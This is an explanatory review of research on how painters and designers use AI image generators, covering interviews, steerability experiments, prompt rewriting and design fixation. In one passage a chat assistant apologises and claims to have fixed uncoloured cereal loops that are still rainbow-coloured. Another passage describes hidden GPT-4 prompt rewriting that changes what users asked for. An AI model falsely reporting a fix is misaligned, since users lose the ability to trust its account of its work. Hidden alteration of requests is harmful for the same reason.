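Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Human End?*, interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters about their work and their views of AI, once a year from 2021 to 2025. At the start, 11 were professionals and six were hobbyists. Thirteen took part every year, and 14 took part in 2025. The researchers kept each year's answers separate, so they didn't have to rely on the painters' memory of their earlier views.

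In 2021 the painters knew AI mainly from avatar makers and photo filters, and many were mildly curious about it. Many turned against it in 2022, when AI pictures filled their forums. One painter said she drew a forest from a particular place she had been, while a model only retrieved what forests statistically look like. Another asked what her signature was worth if people could no longer tell the difference.

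Between 2022 and 2024, several professionals began using models for references, colour schemes, backgrounds and rough sketches to show clients, but still made the final selection and corrections themselves. They weren't always convinced that this was better. One still thought in 2024 that his own drawings were better than the AI's, but his colleagues were using AI, and it did in a minute what took him ten days. Hobbyists didn't have professional deadlines and could be more selective.

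By 2025 some painters kept the model out of certain parts of their work. A hobbyist the researchers call P14 drew the sketch by hand, let the model fill in the base colours, corrected what looked wrong and did the final details herself. P6, a professional, used AI for backgrounds, colour references and sometimes rough layouts, but never for a character's face. She said that if the model designed the face, she would feel she was approving someone else's work.

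The painter decides on these human-only zones before seeing what the model produces, which makes them different from corrections. They aren't necessarily the things the model does worst. P14 handed over the colouring because she had always got stuck on it herself. P6 kept the faces because, for her, they held a character's expression and personality.

Only two of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 said they would limit AI to early ideas. Five reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment, and six found AI pictures monotonous. One design student (P4) could no longer say what he contributed, since the tools could do in seconds what he had spent years practising.

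An earlier paper on the study, *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), describes painters moving from resistance to pragmatic adoption and then to reflective reconsideration. In the later paper, Meng and colleagues say that these stages overlapped and that only some painters reached the last one, which fits cases like P4's better. Both papers rely on the painters' own descriptions of their work rather than recordings of it. The pressure to delegate may also be unusually strong in China's game and web-comic industries, where speed matters a great deal.

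### Reasons for stepping in

In *Creative Expertise and Generative AI in Visual Design Practice*, Matthews, Nairn and colleagues (2026) look more closely at what makes professionals intervene. Five experienced designers who also teach at a university, one of them a lead researcher on the study, spent ten days creating a brand for an invented Scandinavian cereal. They recorded their screens and thought aloud. They had to try AI for every component before working by hand, so they probably ran into more failures than in their ordinary work.

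Sometimes the image did not match the request. One designer wanted grain-coloured cereal loops, gave Froot Loops as an example of what to avoid, and wrote that the cereal should not be coloured. The chat assistant apologised and said it had fixed the problem, but the loops were still rainbow-coloured.

Other images were badly drawn. On one poster, the word "Scandinavian" on the cereal box came out as "scanned man". In a logo for a cereal called Fjord, the J covered the tagline, and repeated requests did not move it.

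An image can also be well drawn and follow the prompt but not suit the style or series it was made for. One model produced an Arctic fox with fur too finely detailed for the designer to use it as a logo. It might have made a good illustration, but a logo has to stay clear at small sizes and match everything else the company prints.

In commercial work, someone other than the maker often requires changes. P2, one of the professional painters, said clients asked for more rounds of revision and more options once AI had made her faster. Regulations can also require changes. In the cereal project, a model misinterpreted the grain's name, Nord Grain Zero, as meaning that the product had no calories, and wrote text that would have broken New Zealand's health regulations, so the designer had to have it rewritten.

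People also step in because they want part of the work to be their own, as P14 did with her sketches and P6 with her faces. The swaps in the prompt logs suggest that people often intervene out of curiosity, when nothing is wrong with the picture.

Nobody has measured how common each of these reasons is, and a single change can have more than one. Better models should remove some of the reasons but not others. A better model would spell "Scandinavian" correctly and leave out the rainbow loops, but clients would still ask for another version. P6 would also have no new reason to leave the faces to the model, since she never said it drew them badly.

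The designers spent much of their effort preserving decisions they had already made. A colour or line of text they had settled on would change when they asked for something else. Matthews and colleagues call preventing these changes "stabilisation" and regard it as a distinct kind of creative labour. The researchers acknowledge that designers have always had to keep a project consistent, but in ordinary software a finished logo doesn't usually change when someone edits the background.

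### Novices and experts

Making pictures and using an image generator are different skills. Seven in ten of the people who revised their prompts in a study by Oppenlaender and colleagues had some education in the arts. Yet only two people used the style terms common among AI artists, although the task was to create an artwork. Some also misunderstood the controls. One typed "remove watermark" into the box for negative terms, when they should have typed only "watermark".

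The researchers conclude that people have to learn how to write prompts. Each participant made only one revision, so they had little chance to learn, and the study can't show how long learning would take. Some of what they lacked also matters less now that some generators reword prompts themselves. The researchers note that Midjourney needed fewer special keywords by its sixth version.

*From Ideation to Refinement* (Mazumder and Rezwana, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people designing with AI. It reports that novices tend to prefer rough sketches and suggested prompts, while experienced designers want fine control and get frustrated when the result doesn't match their intention. But most of the studies didn't compare the two groups directly, so some of the apparent difference may come from the tools and tasks that researchers chose for each group.

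Matthews and colleagues argue that less experienced users would have missed many of the faults their designers caught. That is plausible for faults involving food regulations, but no novices took part in the study. The designers' clearest advantage was that they could also work without the generator. When it couldn't produce a coherent layout, they had it make the logo, mascot and background separately, then assembled the pieces in Photoshop or Illustrator. Several broke the study's rules by going back to ordinary software just to flip a poster or combine partial results. A novice who can't use such software has to reword the request, try again or accept the picture.

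Expertise doesn't always bring more freedom, though. Among the Chinese painters, professionals seemed to delegate earlier or more often than hobbyists, even when they had misgivings, because their colleagues and clients expected it.

### When people stop

People sometimes stop because they have the picture they want, but that doesn't seem to have been the usual ending in the Midjourney logs. Threads averaged 0.4 prompts with an upscaled picture, so in at least about 60% of threads the user never enlarged one. Some of these users were probably just playing, with no particular picture to finish.

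Professionals also settle for less than they want. All five designers in the cereal project said they had become complacent and accepted "passable" or "adequate" work. One spent more than 15 minutes trying to get a simple halo added to a logo, then accepted an unsatisfactory version. Many of the designers accepted pictures they thought would normally fail an internal review, because the last improvements would have taken too much time and effort. Long waits and the return of old errors had also worn down their motivation.

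Stopping early can be reasonable. Suppose a good halo is worth ten minutes of a designer's time, and each attempt takes two minutes. Another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. If she begins with no idea of that chance and judges only by results, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts it at

p = 1/(n + 2)

after n failures in a row. The chance is 50% before the first attempt, 25% after two failures and 20% after three, so she should stop after the third. If an attempt took only 30 seconds, the threshold would fall to 5%, and she could reasonably continue until the 18th failure. A faster model can therefore make people more persistent without being any better at halos. But the designer still has to inspect every attempt, and that takes time however fast the model is.

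Other people stop because they no longer know what to try next. The artists whom Guo and colleagues watched could get stuck after a long series of prompts and struggle to find an earlier version worth returning to. Some forgot what they had tried and repeated it. To help, the researchers built PromptMap, which displays prompts as a branching tree so a person can see which version led to which and start a new branch from any of them.

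Eight people tried the system. One went back to an idea from an early attempt and developed it further, while another remained stuck because the model couldn't produce what they wanted. Participants found it easier to return to earlier attempts than with their usual tools, but the researchers helped them operate the system and didn't run a comparison. The test therefore can't show whether a better record of earlier attempts helps people make better pictures or only leads them to abandon fewer.

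In paid work, the client may be the one who decides when a drawing is finished. At P2's company, one concept drawing a week was once considered fast. By 2025 she could produce three or four a day with AI, for about the same pay. Her clients asked for more because the work was faster, and they could send a drawing back for another round after she considered it finished.

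## Steerability: whether people can reach the image they want

A designer who gives up on a logo's halo after 15 minutes may have run into either of two limits, both of which leave her with the same unsatisfactory result. The model may be unable to draw the halo she wants, in which case she needs a better model. Or it may be able to draw it from a prompt she hasn't found, in which case she needs a better way of telling it what she wants.

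### Two gaps

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these limits by comparing three scores. If a person could score every conceivable picture by how well it suits her purpose, the three would be the scores of the best conceivable picture, the best picture the model can make with any prompt and seed, and the picture she gets.

producibility gap = best conceivable − best the model can make

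steerability gap = best the model can make − picture she gets

total shortfall = producibility gap + steerability gap

Say that Ines, the designer with the night-ride poster, would give her ideal poster 10 points. The best poster the model can make is worth 9, because the model can't quite reproduce the cut edges of her linocuts. After an hour of prompting, she has one worth 5. Her shortfall of 5 points consists of a producibility gap of 1 and a steerability gap of 4. If a new model could make her ideal poster but she still got only a 5 from it, the producibility gap would fall to 0 and the steerability gap would rise to 5.

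The steerability gap isn't a measure of the user's skill, because vague prompts are only one possible cause. The model may also fail to follow a clear prompt, the random noise may happen to give a poor result, or the user may stop too early. The best picture the model can make might even need a prompt that nobody would think of typing.

*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives examples of both gaps. The researchers trained diffusion models on data with deliberate faults, such as rare concepts and incomplete captions. As the data got worse, prompts quickly stopped producing some concepts, but the researchers could often still produce them by adjusting the model's internal values. In some cases where the researchers asked for objects in positions that the training data lacked, every method almost always failed, which points to a producibility gap.

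A program that always returned the same picture of a lighthouse would have no steerability gap, because everyone would get the best picture it can make, but it would be useless. Bentley (2025), in her MIT thesis *The Steerability of Generative Models*, sets a more useful aim of making everything a model can produce easy for people to reach. How close a model comes to this is hard to tell, since nobody can list every picture it can produce. *GenCtrl* (2026) proposes treating the model as a black box and estimating, with probabilistic guarantees, which outputs a user can reach through dialogue.

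### Copying a picture the model has already made

In ordinary use, nobody knows how good a picture the model could have made, or exactly how the person would score it. Vafa and colleagues avoided both problems by having a model make a picture and then asking people to reproduce it with the same model. The researchers know the person's goal because it is the picture on the screen, and the producibility gap is zero because the model has already made that picture. If the goal image is worth 10 points and the person's image gets 5, the steerability gap accounts for all 5 missing points. If the goal had been a photograph, some of those points might have been lost because the model couldn't make it.

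Vafa and colleagues tested ten models: four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, DALL-E 2 and 3, two Flux models, Ideogram 2 Turbo and Photon Flash. They used captions from a public collection to generate 554 goal images. Through Prolific, a paid research site, they recruited 277 people, who tried five times to reproduce each goal image they received. Participants saw each result before writing the next prompt, but never saw the original caption or seed. Other people gave 18,550 ratings of how well the participants had done. The researchers presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025; the figures here come from the preprint.

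Raters said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the pictures if they had been aiming for the goal image. They would be very dissatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with 10%. These figures cover all five attempts, so they probably overstate how often people finished with a bad copy.

Practice helped, but not reliably. Raters judged the fifth picture closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash. Within a model family, larger models were only slightly easier to steer than smaller ones.

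Part of this shortfall would remain even with perfect wording, because if someone typed the exact caption used to generate the goal image, the generator would still start from different noise and produce a different picture. The satisfaction ratings don't separate this effect from the trouble people had describing what they saw.

In another test, raters saw a person's prompt beside two pictures, the goal and the one the model had made from that prompt, and chose which one the prompt described better. They chose the goal 54% of the time for first prompts and 62% for fifth prompts. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that models often fail to produce what a reader would expect from the prompt. The fifth-prompt figure supports them better than the first-prompt figure, which is close to an even split. Raters would split evenly if both pictures suited the words equally well, as can easily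 happen with a short prompt.

### Learning, luck and extra attempts

Each new attempt also uses new random noise, so a person can get a closer picture without learning anything. If all five attempts were equally good on average, the fifth would beat the first half the time, but the best of the five would be one of the four later attempts 80% of the time.

People seem to improve much more when their first attempt is compared with their best one than when it is compared with their last. Vafa and colleagues scored the pictures with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. On average, a person's best attempt scored 23% higher than their first. For the eight models that accept a seed, the fifth and last attempt averaged only about 9% higher than the first (0.695 against 0.639).

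The researchers tested how much of the gain required looking at the pictures. They took the first prompts from 100 of these sessions and had GPT-4o, a language model, write more detailed variations without seeing the goal or the picture the prompt had produced. With as many rewrites as the person had made, the best resulting picture achieved 52% of the human gain. With 20 rewrites, it achieved 87%.

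GPT-4o's rewrites benefited from fresh noise just as the human ones did, and DreamSim picked the best result by comparing it with the goal, which somebody would have to do in practice. The request for more detail may also have helped GPT-4o, since the goal images came from detailed captions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that half of what people did was pointless. Still, people who could see the goal and every result gained only about twice as much as GPT-4o did rewriting blind.

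Letting people choose the seed made no detectable difference. The average similarity was 0.674 when they could choose and 0.672 when they couldn't. With about 4.3 billion possible seeds, they had almost no chance of finding the one used to generate the goal image.

The researchers limited one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, to three seeds, two seeds or one. With one seed, the goal image and all the attempts started from the same noise. People came closer to their goals as the number of seeds fell, which narrowed the steerability gap. But the restriction also widened the producibility gap, because the model could make fewer pictures and so came less close to those that other companies' models had made.

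Vafa and colleagues found similar difficulties with text. Five language models rewrote news headlines in a particular style, and 62 people tried to get the models to reproduce those rewrites in five attempts. One person had to make "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night" sound like the title of an academic article. Fewer than one in five ratings of the results were "very satisfied". In 47% of cases, raters judged the last headline closer to the goal than the first, which is no better than chance. The task was harder than ordinary writing in one respect, because people could not use any word that appeared in the goal headline but not in the original, while writers can normally type the word they want.

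### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

People who have trouble describing a picture in words might do better by choosing between pictures. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 500 people and Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model whose noise the researchers could change directly. Each person wrote one prompt and got a picture. In each of four further rounds, the software showed two variations, and the person chose one of them or kept the current picture.

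The software makes a variation by mixing the current noise with fresh noise:

new noise = [(1 − s) × current noise + s × fresh noise] / √[(1 − s)² + s²]

The division keeps the mixture at the strength the model was trained on. When s is 0.1, the current noise has a weight of 0.99 and the fresh noise 0.11, so the picture changes a little. At 0.5, both have a weight of 0.71. At 1, only fresh noise is left, and the person sees an unrelated picture for the same prompt.

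In one version, the software also learned how large a change to offer in each round. The researchers trained it on 60,000 simulated sessions, in which a program always picked the picture that looked most like the goal. People tried to copy general pictures and geometric tile patterns, which are especially hard to describe. The gains below are increases in DreamSim similarity to the goal from the first picture to the last.

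| Method | Gain, general pictures | Last closer than first | Gain, tile patterns | Last closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing, untrained suggestions | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing, trained suggestions | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

People who chose among trained suggestions improved more than twice as much as people who rewrote their prompts. People who chose among untrained suggestions improved 1.6 times as much on general pictures and 1.8 times as much on tiles. According to the conference version's abstract, "simple image-based steering mechanisms" more than doubled the improvement, but in the preprint only the trained suggestions did.

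The comparison favours choosing in two ways. First, people who were choosing could refuse both suggestions and keep a good picture, while people who were rewriting were scored on their fifth attempt even if their third was better. Second, DreamSim was used both to guide the training and to measure the result. The estimates are also rough. The gain of 0.025 from rewriting has a standard error of 0.010, so the true ratio could be well below or above two.

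Even so, the result is surprising because people could communicate so little. Four rounds with three options each allow only 81 sequences of choices. Rewriting the prompt let people express far more but helped less. People seem to recognise a step in the right direction more easily than they can describe it.

Seeing two suggestions at a time doesn't give a person much idea of what else is available. *PolyGandr* (2026) describes an interface that lays out sample pictures on a map to show the range of pictures the model makes under a given prompt. A person can place a lens over a promising area and generate more pictures around it. The map could help someone who doesn't know that the model can make the picture they want.

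### Counting the attempts

Two years earlier, *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023) measured steerability by how many attempts a person needs to get close enough to a target image. In an online game, players tried to reproduce a picture with Stable Diffusion 2.1. After each prompt, they saw the new picture and a similarity score out of 100. Between March and May 2023, about 2,250 players submitted 51,026 prompts for 191 targets. Players averaged about nine prompts for each target they tried.

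The measure uses a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. Here the states are bands of scores. A small example needs only three bands: low, middle and high, where high is good enough to stop. Suppose players' prompts have these results:

| Current score | Next is low | Next is middle | Next is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 30% | 10% |
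| Middle | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Let L be the expected number of further attempts from a low score and M the number from a middle one. Each attempt costs one, and then the player continues from wherever they land:

L = 1 + 0.6L + 0.3M

M = 1 + 0.2L + 0.5M

The solution is L = 5.7 and M = 4.3. If 50% of first prompts score low, 40% middle and 10% high, a player needs on average 1 + 0.5 × 5.7 + 0.4 × 4.3, or about 5.6 attempts. If a better model let players with a middle score fall back to a low score only 10% of the time and reach a high score 40% of the time, the average would drop to about 4.5.

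Vodrahalli and Zou divided scores into five bands of about 20 points each, estimated the chances separately for every target, and calculated the expected number of attempts needed to score above 80. Players needed fewer attempts for cities, nature and famous people than for fantasy scenes and AI-generated art. When the target showed a famous person or landmark, players who named the subject in a prompt reached that score faster. Players needed more attempts when the prompt that generated the target produced very different pictures with different seeds.

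The number of attempts is an easy measure to understand, but the chain doesn't account for how many attempts a player has already made. It gives a player with a score of 50 the same prospects on the second attempt as on the twelfth, when they may have run out of ideas. The measure also mixes the two gaps, because some targets were photographs that the model might have been unable to match. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing a favourable seed for each target and awarding 100 points to the picture that the original caption produced with that seed.

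Players' average score rose over a session from 51.9 to 70.3 according to the paper's main text, or from 56.7 to 73.0 according to its appendix. Yet only 48.6% of individual revisions raised the score, while 10.2% left it roughly unchanged and the remaining 41% lowered it.

The score probably helped. A player who added "oil painting" and saw the score rise from 52 to 58 knew to keep the phrase, while the people in Vafa's study had to judge by eye. The seed also stayed the same, so any change in the score came from the change in the words. Players had about nine attempts instead of five, and the researchers seem to have counted each player's best picture as the final one. Players could also stop whenever they liked, and people tend to stop after a success.

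The two sets of results can't be compared directly. The game's score came from CLIP, a program that represents images as lists of numbers, and the score's correlation with players' similarity ratings was just under 0.6. Some players may have learned what raised the score rather than what made the picture look right.

Different players reached high scores with quite different prompts, and each tended to keep their own wording and make small changes to it. When GPT-4 played the same game with access to the target and the scores, it needed no more attempts than people did in any category, and it kept improving for about 15 rounds.

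### What happens when the model improves

A better model can follow instructions that an older one could not, but only if people give them. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a new model's benefit depends on people giving such instructions. In December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to reproduce one of 15 stock images from business, graphic design and architecture. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts and received $4, plus $8 if their best picture was in the top fifth.

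The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with hidden prompt rewriting by GPT-4. They then generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged the pictures' similarity to the target. Averaging removes most of the luck that complicates Vafa's results, because one lucky seed couldn't give a prompt a high average.

People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, on a measure whose maximum is 1. Their prompts were 24% longer and contained the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so they seem to have added description and not padding. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers ran the prompts again on the other model:

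| Prompts written for | Run on | Gain over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 (starting point) |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020, not distinguishable from zero |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |

About half the improvement came from the better model, and the other half from people writing prompts that made use of it. The longer prompts did little to improve DALL-E 2's images. The total improvement was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the estimate of the prompts' share is less certain than that of the model's.

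Jahani and colleagues also give a formula for how much effort a person should make. The quality of the picture is

Q = 1 − e^(−msx)

where m is the model's capacity, s is the person's skill and x is the effort they put in. Each unit of effort costs k. The person does best when x = ln(ms/k) / (ms). The researchers say that this amount rises as the model improves, but it does so only while ms is less than about 2.7 times k, which means that effort has to be expensive. If s is 1 and k is 0.1, doubling m from 0.4 to 0.8 reduces the best amount of effort from 3.5 to 2.6, while quality rises from 0.75 to 0.88. So a better model could also lead people to try less hard and still leave them with a better picture. In the experiment they wrote more, but they had to submit ten prompts and could win a bonus.

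GPT-4's hidden rewriting of prompts reduced the advantage over DALL-E 2 from 0.0164 to 0.0069, a loss of 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers found that GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or slightly changed the meaning. For example, someone who asked for a plain white mug might have got a rustic one on a sunlit table. The true loss may be larger, because the instruction meant to stop GPT-4 from rewriting prompts in the ordinary DALL-E 3 group didn't always work.

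GPT-4 rewrote prompts to make the picture better in general, but these people wanted one particular picture. Someone with only a vague idea might welcome the sunlit table. A newer assistant with access to the earlier pictures and the whole conversation may also come closer to what the person wants. But if it rewrites the prompt without showing the new version, it can mislead someone who is trying to learn which words work, because the image model never received the words they typed.

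### How far copying resembles creative work

Few people use an image generator to copy a picture they already have. The copying task is harder than most creative work because it allows only one answer, down to the angle and lighting. Ines would accept hundreds of different foxes, as long as the poster had the right mood and left room for the title.

In another way, copying is easier, because the complete goal image stays on the screen, while Ines has to work from an idea that may be hazy and may change as she sees results. Vafa's goal images also came from random captions, which tend to produce fairly typical pictures, and an artist may want something the model rarely makes. The 60% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many people are dissatisfied in practice. The trouble people had describing a picture and getting the model to follow the description should apply better to everyday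 use.

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) offers some evidence from people who worked on their own ideas. It compared ordinary prompting with a system that asks the person questions about the picture. Participants rated the system higher for helping them convey what they wanted (an average of 5.85, against 5.09 for ordinary prompting). The difference was larger for helping them clarify their own intentions (4.91 against 3.88). Copying tasks can't reveal that second benefit, because the intention is already settled. Even with the questions, one participant felt that the model had ignored some of their prompts and that the image they had in mind was impossible to create. That person couldn't tell which of the two gaps was responsible.

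A more serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that people in Vafa's main study could use only text, so they couldn't sketch the layout or repaint a corner. Every attempt also started from scratch, so someone who got a vineyard right but the sky wrong could lose the vineyard while fixing the sky. The results measure how well people can steer with prompts, and people with more tools should do better. A fair test of those tools would need care, because anyone allowed to upload the goal image as a reference could copy it without steering.

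Xie and Chen's *Enhancing AI Image-Generation* shows more closely what words can and can't change. They asked 11 people, nearly all familiar with the software, to reproduce 12 artworks with Stable Diffusion XL. Each person edited an AI-written caption to describe the artwork better. The researchers then generated one picture from the edited caption and one from the original caption, with the same settings, and 57 people voted on which was closer to the artwork.

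The edited caption won for nine of the 12 artworks and received 68% of all votes. It lost for two line drawings and a watercolour, in one case by 39 votes to 6, so a person can make a caption worse while trying to make it more accurate. Edits worked most clearly on broad features. In one portrait, "headshot portrait" made the figure larger and "facing forward" turned the body to the front. But the face still looked to the side, and "slightly tilting her head up" had no visible effect. Participants also found it hard to control where objects appeared. A sketch or a stick-figure pose would have fixed most of these problems in a minute or two.

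### Tests on newer models

The ten models in Vafa's main study date from 2022 to 2024, and the choosing experiment used one model from 2022. Newer models follow long prompts more closely, which should narrow the steerability gap. No published study seems to have repeated the task with human participants using models from late 2026, so the size of the change is unknown.

*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this, using GPT-Image-1.5 and a Gemini 3.1 version of Nano Banana as generators. Another AI model takes the person's place. It describes a target image to the generator, compares the result with the target and sends corrections, for up to ten turns. The generator never sees the target, but it receives its previous picture and the earlier messages, so it doesn't have to start again each turn. The 140 targets include charts, geometric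 diagrams, graphs of functions and photographs.

The quality of the instructions made the biggest difference. Pictures made from GPT-5.2's instructions scored about one point higher out of ten than those made from the instructions of Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model. GPT-5.2 mentioned coordinates, labels and numbers in its corrections, while Qwen3-VL wrote mostly about colour and shape and usually stopped after one turn.

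Whether corrections helped depended on the generator. With Nano Banana, the pictures got closer to the target over successive turns. With GPT-Image-1.5, the average change was close to zero or negative. GPT-5.2 kept sending it corrections until the turn limit, and the final picture was still worse than the first in about a third of cases, so a user could describe every fault correctly and still end up with a worse picture.

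AI judges gave most of these scores, so they need some caution. Three of the researchers also rated the pictures that GPT-Image-1.5 made for GPT-5.2, and they were stricter, giving an average of 6.9 out of ten for easy pie charts and 4.4 for hard geometry diagrams. Their ratings agreed only moderately with one another. The targets came from plotting software and cameras, so the producibility gap may account for some of the missing points. An AI model that can write out coordinates is also quite different from a person looking for the right word for a colour.

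Hakimov and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.2 could write to GPT-Image-1.5 in each turn. With only ten tokens, or about seven words, the first picture was sparse and the last was usually an obvious improvement. With 200 tokens, the final pictures were better but improved less on the first ones, which were already good. The share of last attempts that beat the first is therefore a poor way to compare generations of models. An old generator whose pictures go from 3 points to 5 over five attempts would get a perfect improvement rate, while a new one whose pictures score 8 from the first attempt to the last would do no better than chance.

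## Intent: goals known in advance and goals found while looking

Unlike the participants in the copying experiments, people who make their own pictures don't always start with a fixed goal. Some have a complete picture in mind, while others know only that they need, for example, a poster for a bicycle club, and learn what kind they like from the pictures the generator produces.

The same person can be in both positions at once. Ines knew from the start that she wanted a fox in the lower left and an empty sky for the title, but she hadn't thought about the viewpoint. If a picture drawn from kerb height delights her, she may have liked low viewpoints all along without putting it into words, or the picture may have given her a new preference. An onlooker couldn't tell which, and she might not be able to either.

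### Why the steerability gap needs a fixed goal

The steerability gap is the difference between two scores, one for the best picture the model can make and one for the picture the person gets. Both scores depend on what the person wants, so the difference only makes sense if that stays the same.

Suppose one of Ines's early pictures happens to include a heron standing in a puddle, and she likes it so much that she makes the poster about the heron instead.

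| Picture | Score by her wishes at the start | Score by her wishes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Best fox poster the model can make | 9 | 6 |
| Heron poster she chooses | 3 | 9 |

If the model can't make anything worth more than 9 by either set of wishes, her steerability gap is 6 by the first set and 0 by the second. Using the first set counts a happy discovery as a failure. Using the second doesn't measure steering well either, because a program that persuaded people to like whatever it drew would also get a 0. Her final wishes also depend on the random seed. If another seed had put a hedgehog in the puddle, she might now want a hedgehog.

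Researchers who study people who don't yet know what they want tend to measure things like how many ideas people consider, how original the results are and how people feel about the process. These measures can show that a tool is useful, but not how far someone's final picture is from the best one available.

### The case for exploring

People who value exploration don't see the heron as an error. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) summarise a view from writers on craft that makers develop their ideas as they work with the tool and the material, rather than imposing a finished mental plan on passive material. A designer in their own study made a similar point about image generators. He said that in older methods you make something visual and then look at it, but when he had to settle the details before seeing a picture, he had to imagine what his prompt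 would produce, and he might not know.

The participants in *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) were mostly computer scientists making posters. One said that at first "you may not know what you really want". Another said that an unexpected suggestion went in a direction they would never have thought of, and that seeing it led "down another rabbit hole".

In the Geneplore model, a psychological theory by Finke, Ward and Smith, people think creatively by first producing half-formed ideas without much regard for the goal, and then working out what those ideas might be good for. On this theory, people can settle on a definite goal too early. Other research on creativity suggests that original ideas often link distantly related concepts, and an odd picture can supply a link that the person would not have looked for.

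### Fixation and anchoring

But the first picture may look so finished that people stop exploring alternatives. Design researchers call this fixation, which Jansson and Smith defined in 1991 as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits a design. In their experiments, designers who saw an example solution produced about as many designs as those who didn't, but their designs were more like the example.

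Anchoring is a broader effect, in which a starting point pulls later judgments towards it. If Ines's first poster is very blue, a slightly less blue one may look warm to her. Fixation affects which ideas she considers and anchoring affects how she judges them, but people who write about image generators often use the words interchangeably. Neither word fits a designer who keeps the fox because the club has already approved it.

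Peng, Qian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 novice artists for *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation*. One artist said that a generated image had changed their idea of a character, who originally had a much rounder face. The artist was sad not to have put the original idea into words before seeing the image.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with some design experience 20 minutes to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar. Everyone saw the same example, a robot with 14 features that the researchers could look for in the sketches. A third of the participants had no help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use Midjourney V4. Under the researchers' statistical model, a typical sketch shared about 3.3 features with the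 example when people had no help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney.

Midjourney and image search both seem to have increased fixation, and the difference between them is too small for this study to establish. The researchers also estimate that people produced fewer and less varied ideas with Midjourney than with no help, and did even worse with image search. The Midjourney estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with no difference.

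The scores also measure fixation on the researchers' example robot, not on the model's first image. Participants' prompts averaged 3.5 words, and 57% mentioned a robot or chatbot. Sketches shared more features with the example when the Midjourney pictures just before them did too (a correlation of 0.56). Participants may have copied the pictures, or they may have already been set on a robot and so both asked for robots and drawn them.

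The evidence that people get stuck on the model's own pictures comes from individual cases. One participant typed "goddess", got pictures of women and drew three similar women's faces. That participant's fixation score was low because the faces had little in common with the robot. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement". It doesn't always happen. Another participant began with "dragon", looked at eight sets of pictures, abandoned a robot modelled on Einstein and finished with an abstract design.

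*Inkspire* (2025) describes the findings on generative AI and fixation as contradictory, and mentions a system called DesignAID that inspired people more than search-based tools did.

### Separating ideas from pictures

Wen and colleagues built the HAICo system to prevent fixation by showing people ideas before finished pictures. A person types a task, such as encouraging students to spend less time on their phones. In the divergent mode, which is meant to widen the search, the system fills a grid with ideas from distant fields such as mythology, history and internet culture. One of them, "Interrupting Cow", came from a meme. The person can edit the ideas, ask for more or add their own, and then choose one for the system to draw.

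The convergent mode is for refining a picture. It addresses the "gulf of envisioning", the gap between the picture people have in mind and the prompt they can write. Wen and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a street scene to feel "more lively". The model might brighten the colours, change the time of day or add people. The person often can't predict which, and may accept the first tolerable version without considering the others. HAICo turns such a request into named settings, each with several options, that the person can change before the system generates another image.

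In the study, 24 people made one set of posters with HAICo and another with ChatGPT, in varying order and on different topics. Both systems used GPT-5 for text and the same OpenAI image models.

| Measure | HAICo | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas turned into pictures, per person | 2.88 | 2.04 |
| Refinement prompts per idea | 1.56 | 2.94 |
| Originality, rated out of 5 | 3.22 | 2.41 |
| Variety among a person's chosen posters (average distance between images) | 0.48 | 0.36 |
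| Usability, out of 100 | 81 | 64 |

Five raters judged the posters' originality without knowing which system had produced each one. They found no significant difference in how well the posters promoted their message. Participants also chose about the same number of posters as ready to print.

These results show that people made more original posters with HAICo, but not that they were less fixated. Some of the originality may have come from GPT-5's list of remote ideas, and not from seeing the list before making a picture. To test the effect of the order, researchers could give every participant the same list, half of them before their first picture and half after it. HAICo's ideas also come with illustrations, so people start by seeing several small pictures instead of a single finished one.

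Five participants said ChatGPT was still useful when they already had a clear picture in mind, though one of them added that such cases were very rare. They may be rare for people like those in this study, who had no art training and had just received a topic from a researcher. They are probably more common among illustrators, who may already have a character in mind.

### The argument for intervening before an image exists

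Wang and Pushkarna, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that people should be able to correct a model's interpretation of their prompt before it draws anything. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A prompt leaves much of the picture open.
2. The model fills in the rest without consulting the person.
3. Once people see a polished picture, they stay close to it.
4. Later versions therefore reflect the model's choices more than what the person wanted.
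5. If people can see and change the model's assumptions before it draws, they largely set the starting point themselves.

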